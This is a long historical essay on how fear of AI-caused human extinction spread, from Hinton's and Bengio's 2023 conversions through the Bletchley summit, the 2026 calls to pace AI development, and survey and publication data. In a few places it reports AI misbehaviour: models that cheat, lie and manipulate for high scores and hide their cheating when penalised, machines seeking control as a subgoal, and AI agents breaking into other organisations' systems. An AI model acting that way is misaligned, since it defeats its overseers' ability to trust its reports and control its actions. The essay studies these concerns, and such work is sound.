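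One of his reasons was what the new chatbots could do. IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 knew far more than any person and could already do simple reasoning, and that he expected it to improve quickly.

His other reason was more theoretical. At Google he had been trying to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power, and this made him see what digital machines gain in return for the extra power they use. In a passage reproduced in the notes *Geoffrey Hinton*, he explained that exactly the same digital model can run on thousands of machines. Each copy can learn from different data, and all of them can then combine what they have learned by sharing the changes to their internal settings. They do not need to talk to one another, as the machines Alan Turing imagined did to sharpen their wits. People can pass on knowledge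 only by talking, writing or showing, which is far slower.

Bengio gave a similar explanation in July 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. Systems such as ChatGPT, he said, had made them think it could arrive within a few years or decades. He later said he had taken a public stand that year "with many other peers".

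Hinton and Bengio had known about the arguments for years. Both signed the 2015 open letter. David Krueger had studied at Bengio's institute in Montreal, and he says in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he went into AI specifically because he was worried about existential risk. Hinton's account of changing his mind is more believable than most, because there is a record of him predicting in 2015 that human-level AI would arrive much later than he now expects.

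The systems themselves seem to have convinced both men, which the arguments alone had not done. Neither man says that he found a new argument for the danger in 2023, but both changed their estimates of how soon it would matter. Once they thought clever machines were close, they needed to explain why such machines would be dangerous, and the explanation was already available. Hinton warned that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon work out that gaining more control helps with almost any task. Bostrom had called this idea instrumental convergence, though Hinton may have reached it independently.

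Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, watched the same chatbots improve but concluded that they were a poor route to human-level intelligence. At first even Bengio seemed less alarmed than Hinton. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* grouped him with LeCun as not quite agreeing with Hinton, although he had already helped with the pause letter and would sign a much starker statement later that month.

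### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published a one-sentence statement. It called on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Krueger had suggested using a single sentence. He was by then at Cambridge and had co-written *ARCHES*, the 2020 survey of possible research on existential risk from AI. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the charity, said in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that a list of thirty possible remedies would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the statement to Hinton and a few other well-known experts. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed it.

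The Center for AI Safety introduced its *Statement on AI Risk* as an attempt to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh, while they keep quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can end this silence even if it changes nobody's opinion. Hendrycks said that many scientists had been "silently speaking among each other" (KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*). Some AI researchers had similarly told Holden Karnofsky ten years earlier that they were afraid of seeming unserious.

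The 2015 letter had attracted signatures by leaving out extinction. The 2023 statement was about extinction but didn't say how likely it was, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it, so people who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign alongside people who expected AI to kill them.

Many of the signatories had a long history in the subject, including Jaan Tallinn, Martin Rees, Dustin Moskovitz, Shane Legg and Ray Kurzweil. Peter Singer, who had turned down Hugo de Garis's request for a book on artilect ethics, signed too. The statement's phrase "global priority" had appeared in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk. But the signatories also included professors from Chinese universities, experts on pandemics and climate change, and an inventor of public-key cryptography, few of whom had any connection with the Extropians or effective altruism.

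The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the charity's funding was opaque, and the charity didn't immediately answer a question about it from the Los Angeles Times (*Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology*, 2023). Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, including a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so Open Philanthropy had almost certainly chosen the charity without knowing what was about to happen. It recommended another $4 million in April 2023, a month before the statement (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*). In October it recommended a final $1.9 million to cover about a year of running costs (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*).

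### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspected the company heads of two motives, advertising and control over regulation. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, and the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Sam Altman's position. Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, and the Los Angeles Times recalled that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for rules and then helped to write them. Altman had just told the Senate that he supported licences for makers of the most capable models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one.

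The usual reply is that the worry is older than the products. Altman's blog post warning about superhuman machines came out ten months before he and Musk announced OpenAI. Hinton gave up his job, and Russell and Bengio were not selling a chatbot. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the danger, but a weaker one to the claim that they found it useful, since people can profit from a fear they sincerely hold.

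The companies' actions when safety required them to give something up are better evidence of how worried their leaders were. Those leaders did not sign the pause letter, which called on them to stop training, but they did sign the statement, which made no demands of them. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of their worry than Hinton's resignation is of his.

The other charge was that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote a paper cited in the pause letter, objected especially to hearing about runaway machines from people who had put billions of dollars into building them. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) he listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate dangers. The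 Future of Life Institute pointed to its support for the European Union's AI law, which deals mostly with ordinary harms. But attention is limited, so one set of problems may still have been neglected even if both deserved attention.

### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the extinction statement very carefully, and a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement does not deserve all the credit for the summit, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI an urgent subject for ministers. In April the government had promised £100 million for a task force on the new models. The week before the statement came out, Sunak had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats".

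The British government organised and paid for the summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing and I. J. Good had once talked about intelligent machines. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because it is hard to keep them aligned with human intent. The declaration did not mention extinction, but governments had adopted the community's vocabulary, and they asked Bengio to lead an international report on the science.

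Britain turned its task force into an AI Safety Institute, which tested new models before their release. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that Krueger spent six months helping to set it up. The United States announced its own institute, and Christiano later became its head of safety. In 2023, AI systems created the political demand for expertise, and almost the only people governments could find who had already spent years on AI risk were in the older community.

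### How the worry lost ground

Concern about existential risk from AI was less prominent two years after ChatGPT's release than one year after. On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever led the company's research on controlling superintelligence. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Sutskever changed sides, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

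The interim chief executive said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but many people still saw the affair as an attempted coup by people afraid of AI. The timing was bad for effective altruism, because a New York jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud on the second day of the Bletchley summit. OpenAI had given its non-profit board power over the business so that safety could come before profit, but the staff and investors now appeared able to overrule the board.

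In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to make AI companies act on the risk of extinction. The bill would have required companies to take precautions against disasters caused by models that cost more than $100 million to train. The political arm of Hendrycks's charity co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although leaders at OpenAI and Google had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anthropic, whose chief had said the same, thought after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone was using them for something risky. A year later he signed a milder law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans.

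The third international summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, whereas the one at Bletchley had been called the AI Safety Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

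The worry declined even though AI systems kept improving, so more capable systems don't automatically make people more worried. OpenAI released a model that could reason through hard problems step by step in the same month as the Californian veto. A shortage of money or organisers can't explain the decline, since the community had far more of both than in 2022. No disaster had happened, and American politicians were increasingly afraid of losing to China. Each new model was also less of a shock than ChatGPT had been, and a surprise seems to get more attention than steady progress, even when the steady progress adds up to a larger advance.

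### A bestseller and a proposed ban

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that because companies train modern AI systems instead of designing them part by part, nobody can choose the goals such a system will end up with. They thought a superintelligence would probably have strange goals and would kill everyone while pursuing them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. They concluded that governments should agree to stop work on superintelligence everywhere and enforce the agreement, by military force if necessary.

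Yudkowsky had once wanted to hurry towards the Singularity, and he dismissed relinquishment when Bill Joy proposed it. He had since moved close to supporting it because he had come to think that the alternative was worse, though relinquishment was no easier to carry out than before.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The first signatories of the call included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The institute's lists of signatures show how interest fell and recovered.

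| Date | Open letter | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 |
| February 2024 | A letter written with the Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures | World leaders should act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | 2,672 |
| Autumn 2025 | The statement on superintelligence | Ban superintelligence for now | 134,015 |

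These numbers are only a rough guide, because AI was one of four subjects in the 2024 letter and a celebrity can bring in thousands of signatures. But the book and the statement on superintelligence both found a large audience without a new system that surprised the public as ChatGPT had. Both came from long-established organisations, and neither changed any government's policy.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

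In the summer of 2026 AI agents from leading companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared that July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI had to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman and Musk agreed with him. Amodei had been sceptical on the 2011 phone call with Tallinn, when he said that there might not be a bomb to defuse.

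Two days after the essay, Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, reported that Trump had called the demands for restrictions "a sick conspiracy". The subject was already an issue in the midterm elections by then. On 23 September, the day Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council, Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Six days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

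The accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence", which Trump had begun to use as another name for artificial intelligence. Bostrom had used the word for a machine far beyond human ability. Trump's usage also covered ordinary chatbots, so the community's term had reached the White House without the meaning that made it alarming.

More warnings followed from people with direct knowledge of the systems. Irving (2026), who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI was about 50%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

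Christiano gave three public lectures in November. He now sat on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, though he was speaking only for himself. He argued that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When trainers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. Cheating for a high score resembles the wireheading that Yudkowsky had worried about in 2001, but Christiano could illustrate it with experiments on real systems. He thought that if people built AI as fast as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even, and that they should probably slow down now.

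Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, had no such history in the movement, and Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in 2023. In November 2026 Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it, and he urged the industry to leave its "default path" (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). His warning is some of the best evidence for the influence of the systems themselves, because Meta had long employed LeCun and had been more dismissive of the risk than the other large companies. But he described the danger in terms that Bostrom's readers would have recognised.

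The companies kept racing each other. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public on 19 November. In *AI #195*, Zvi listed a protest at the company on the same day and reported new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The wait would slow the step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion where each machine designs the next one, and would give people time to check each machine first.

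Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Unlike signing a statement, these delays slowed Anthropic's own work. But they are much shorter than the six months the pause letter called for, and the 14-day wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei suggested making law. Phillips (2026) noted in *Call Me A Radical* that Amodei's proposed speed limit immediately drew criticism from the industry. Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

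Altman and Greg Brockman, who proposed limits on superintelligence that same day, wanted shared standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones. The problem they described is real, since a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals, though a suspicious reader could say that the leading companies wanted a law to hold back everyone behind them. The day after the two essays, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos introduced Ergo, a large model that anyone could download and modify. Any waiting period would be hard to enforce on such a model because people can run it on their own machines.

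On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and asked for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Under his bill, the government could break up companies that violated the ban, and courts could send their executives to prison for decades. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. This definition is much broader than Bostrom's, and regulators would have to decide when a system met it.

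Sanders told his audience not to take his word for any of this, because he was no expert. He cited Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20%, and Bengio, who had said "we're playing with fire" (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

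## Competing explanations of the rise, and the data that bear on them

Historians, sociologists and critics have offered at least five explanations of how the worry that AI could cause human extinction spread. Several could be partly true at once, but they imply different things about when the worry would have grown and who would have taken it up.

| Explanation | When the worry should grow | Who should join |
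|---|---|---|
| People slowly learned that humanity can die out | After scientific discoveries and scares, over about two centuries | Scientists and philosophers who study many dangers |
| AI became the subject of a secular apocalypse | When salvation by machines seems near, whatever engineers can actually build | People who hope for immortality or a perfect world |
| Transhumanist ideologies produced both the hope and the fear | As those ideologies spread, from the late 1980s | The same people who want to build general AI |
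| Donors and online forums built a field | After grants, forums and career advice | People those channels recruited |
| People responded reasonably to evidence | After advances in AI | Researchers close to the technology, including many with no earlier ties to the community |

### A slow discovery

Thomas Moynihan, a historian who worked with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, starts his account in the Enlightenment. In *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), he connected the idea of extinction to a change in how philosophers thought about values. People had long imagined the end of the world, but usually as a judgement that would give history its meaning. Many also assumed that anything lost from nature would eventually return. Once philosophers separated the facts of nature from human values, they had to accept that nothing would preserve those values if everyone who held them died.

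Beard and Torres add more concrete reasons why the idea is so recent. Most scientists denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that some enormous bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Until Darwin, most also thought of humans as separate from nature. The accepted account of humanity's fate came from religion. Before the second half of the 20th century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual heat death of the universe.

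One account divides the scholarship since 2002 into three waves. Transhumanists led the first, and effective altruists led the second. In the third, researchers from fields such as earth science and disaster studies have focused less on single causes and more on how failures in food, climate and politics might combine. On this account, effective altruists prioritized AI largely because so few people were working on it, and not necessarily because they thought it the most likely catastrophe.

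Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, though at that point he wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Beard and Torres give the date as 2005, which makes the organising seem to follow Bostrom's 2002 paper. They also credit effective altruism with helping to found Cambridge's centre in 2012, but the movement had only recently been named, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped start the centre, had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays.

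Growing awareness of extinction also fits badly with when people began to organise. Since 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used its Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks the world is to destroying itself. In 1991 it set the clock to 17 minutes before midnight, the furthest ever, and the Extropians list opened the same year. The clock records one magazine's opinion, not the public mood, but 1991 was clearly not a high point of fear about the end of the world. Awareness of extinction made the later argument possible, but it doesn't explain why the argument caught on when it did, or why AI overtook nuclear war as a concern.

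*Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, raises the different objection that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of Moynihan's *X-Risk*. If some of the people who worried about humanity's future cared mainly about the future of their own race or class, a history that leaves them out makes the worry look nobler than it was, though the omission doesn't change when the idea arose.

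### An apocalypse without God

Moynihan argued that people could think clearly about extinction only after religion's influence had weakened. Robert Geraci, by contrast, thought popular writers on AI had kept the religious story and replaced God with technology. He found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in books by Hugo de Garis and others. He also suggested a practical motive, since promises of immortality bring prestige and money to robotics research.

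Geraci's explanation works better for the people he mainly studied, such as Kurzweil and Moravec, who expected machines to save them, than for people who expect machines to kill them. Human extinction would leave no survivors, whereas in religious catastrophes, as Beard and Torres point out, humanity always survives in some form, whether on earth, in an afterlife or in the next cycle of the universe.

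One possible test is to see what believers do when a predicted date passes. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted that the Singularity would come around 2025. It didn't, and he remained certain that superintelligence was dangerous, as a believer in a failed prophecy might. But AI had improved enormously by then, so someone who followed the evidence could also have stayed worried and revised the date.

### The transhumanist bundle

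Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call the relevant ideologies TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, spells out the acronym as "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism". They mostly use "Cosmism" for the ideas of Ben Goertzel, de Garis's former colleague, not for the side de Garis took in his imagined war. Torres also co-wrote the much milder history of the three waves.

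Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build general AI has its roots in 20th-century British and American eugenics. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread in the movement, and that its members talk about "safety" to avoid being held to account. They want researchers to stop trying to build a machine that does everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people can test.

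DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* is about how general AI became a dominant goal, so its argument is more about why people build it than why they fear it. But it does explain why the builders and the worriers were often the same people. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all posted on the Extropians list, and DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference run by people who feared superintelligence.

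The explanation accounts less well for people outside that circle. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had set out the main arguments decades before the Extropians existed, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds after watching chatbots. The acronym also groups people who want to ban superintelligence with people racing to build it. An idea's origin is also a poor guide to whether it is true. For example, eugenicists developed much of modern statistics, including the correlation coefficient, which critics of eugenics still use.

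Some critics inside the field accept part of this explanation and still want to study the risks. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of enormous future value, and so relies on transhumanist and utilitarian assumptions that most people don't share. They call this undemocratic in a field that claims to speak for humanity, and they think it suits elites who are adding to the risk.

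### A field that recruits its own members

In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's paper in the same issue as *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, according to dblp, an index of computer science papers. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities merged into one, which keeps going because recruitment and research support each other. They studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

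These could work together. For example, a student might read a forum, ask for career advice, win an essay prize and get a grant to write a paper, which forum members then discuss and the next student reads. According to a summary of a talk by Ahmed from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, members have also spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, so the community's views keep entering the public debate.

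*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that Ahmed and colleagues also warned of a monoculture. People who learn from the same essays, work for the same few employers and rely on the same donors will tend to make the same mistakes, and few outsiders will be able to correct them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that by choosing to build their own institutions outside universities, the researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

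This explanation is strongest for the years from 2015 to 2022, when a reader worried about AI could first expect to find a job in the field. It can't explain how the first donors came to care, since there was no field yet to recruit them. It also can't explain why the worry became less prominent in 2024, when the field had more money and staff than ever. Recruitment is not a sign of bad faith, because people who want more cancer researchers also pay for scholarships and conferences.

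### The participants' own explanation

Most people in the community would say they worry because the arguments are good and AI keeps improving. The conversions of 2023 fit this explanation well. The decline of 2024 and the calm of many leading researchers after the breakthroughs of 2012 fit it less well, because AI was improving quickly in both periods.

Participants can answer that opinion often lags behind evidence, as it did with tobacco. But advances in AI are evidence for only part of what they believe. A model that passes a law exam is a reason to think that very capable machines are coming soon. The belief that those machines will be hard to control requires different evidence, such as experiments in which models learned to hide their cheating, and those experiments are much more recent than the community.

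### What counts of words and papers can show

Counts of how often people wrote or searched for "existential risk" would miss nearly all of the attention the subject received in 2000, because Bostrom first used the phrase in this sense in 2001. Bill Joy was widely covered in the news in 2000 without adding to the count. Press mentions of "nanotechnology" doubled that year and are a better measure of the attention he received, though a new federal research programme also contributed to the increase. The open letter of 2015 and the pause letter of 2023 both avoided the word "extinction", so a count of that word would miss both. Counts of "superintelligence" have become less useful since President Trump began to use the term for ordinary AI.

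Counts are also too coarse to identify a cause. GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction all came within eleven weeks in the spring of 2023. A graph of monthly mentions would show one peak without showing how much each event contributed to it. Google also scales each of its search graphs to the highest point, so a huge peak in 2023 can make the attention of 2014 look close to zero.

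Bostrom counted papers to show how neglected the subject was. In 2013 he reported that a large academic database held about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". But his search would have missed a paper on nuclear winter or pandemics that didn't use that phrase.

Counts of AI safety papers have the opposite problem, because they include many papers unrelated to extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for work on making AI safe, robust or aligned, followed up the references in eleven influential papers, and kept 383 papers out of nearly 2,800. They found more papers each year from 2016. The largest group was about noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a classifier mistake one object for another. They argue that calling all safety research a response to existential risk misdescribes most of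 it and drives away researchers who don't share that worry.

Their count can't show whether donors or deep learning caused the growth, because Open Philanthropy's first large grants and the wide use of deep learning came at about the same time. They assume that deep learning was part of the cause. They also ended their search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and left out LessWrong and similar forums. So they missed most of what people wrote after ChatGPT, and much of what the existential-risk community wrote in every period.

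A comparison with AI ethics is more helpful. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) says both fields took shape in the mid-2010s as companies put AI into use. Roytburg and Miller counted almost equal numbers of papers from the two at leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. AI ethics did not have the Extropians behind it, and Open Philanthropy was not its main funder. If a field without those advantages grew as large, the spread of AI probably accounts for much of the growth in both.

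The comparison is rough. AI ethics had its own funders and well-documented scandals, and two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, which raises that field's total. The two fields together made up only about 6% of the 102,329 papers at those conferences.

In the same data, the size of the community depends heavily on who counts as a member. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only about safety, but just 1,233 of them had published more than one of the papers in the sample. Stephen McAleese, who has counted staff at safety organisations, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. MIRI put the number working on alignment in mid-2014 at fewer than five. These counts use different definitions, so they can't be treated as a single trend, but the growth is too large for definitions alone to explain.

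Safety and ethics researchers who stay in the field are less divided than their public quarrel suggests. Roytburg and Miller stress how rarely the two groups work together, but of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the study's sample, 51% had touched on both subjects.

### How members say they came in

Organisers have surveyed effective altruists in most years since 2014, asking how they first heard of the movement. Friends and the careers charity 80,000 Hours regularly rank near the top, as Ahmed and colleagues would expect. In older surveys of LessWrong readers, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story was one of the most common routes to the site, though no donor had planned it as recruitment.

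The same surveys suggest that the forums did not produce uniform belief. In the early 2010s, more LessWrong readers picked an engineered pandemic than AI as the disaster most likely to kill nearly everyone, so even among people who had read Yudkowsky at length, most did not put AI first.

Later surveys of effective altruists found that the most involved members cared more about existential risk than others did. The movement may have persuaded them, or people who disagreed may have drifted away and stopped filling in surveys. These surveys also reach only people who joined, most of whom are not religious. Geraci might conclude from this that they need a substitute for faith, while participants would conclude that they don't.

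### What AI researchers believe

The best series of surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have published at leading conferences. The results are now historical, since the 2023 round predates most of the systems that worried people in 2026.

| Round | Median date for machines that do every task better than people | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
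|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

Researchers' estimated date for powerful AI moved one year earlier over six years of progress that included the language model GPT-3, then thirteen years earlier in the year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. This supports the participants' explanation, because the researchers reacted to systems they could use, and few of them had anything to do with the existential-risk community. But while researchers in general came to expect powerful AI sooner, their estimate of the chance that it would end in disaster did not change. Hinton and Bengio therefore noticed the same progress as other researchers but were unusual in how alarmed they became.

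The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, the median answer was 2116, nearly seventy years later than when it asked about every *task*. A person who can do every task of a job can presumably do the job, so the gap comes from the wording. The response rate was also low, with only about 15% of those invited, 2,778 people, answering in 2023. In another survey, in the autumn of 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, but that question was about policy, so its result can't be added to a series of probability estimates.

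Of the 1,090 people who received the questionnaire for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 answered. Among those respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, and both sides in the public argument could claim the people who hold them.

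Field found two clusters of opinion, with some respondents seeing AI as a tool that people can always switch off and others seeing it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had argued about almost the same distinction in 2012. Only 21% of Field's respondents said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although it is central to the case for worrying about AI.

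People who knew the idea were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field concluded that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Field may be right, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The influence may also run the other way, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship that paid for the survey.

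Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts: a passage from Joy's essay, a text by Stuart Russell, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*, or an ordinary *Wired* news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. They found Russell the most convincing. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The result is also weak evidence about how readers reacted to Joy in 2000, when most of them were not AI experts and many were meeting the argument for the first time.

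### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Public opinion polls can't settle how the worry spread, because pollsters rarely repeat a question in the same words for long enough to show a trend. The two American polls of autumn 2026 are the latest examples. Experiments are better suited to testing the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing.

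Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in a 2025 paper. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. They showed participants randomly chosen news headlines that warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or praised AI's benefits. Then they asked how worried participants were about each kind of risk.

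People who saw headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that warnings about extinction leave less for present harms.

The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, not the effect of hearing such warnings for years. They also tested only part of the complaint, since critics such as Gebru are at least as concerned about where money, researchers and legislators' time go. Even if people can worry about both biased software and extinction, money that a foundation spends on one is not available for the other.
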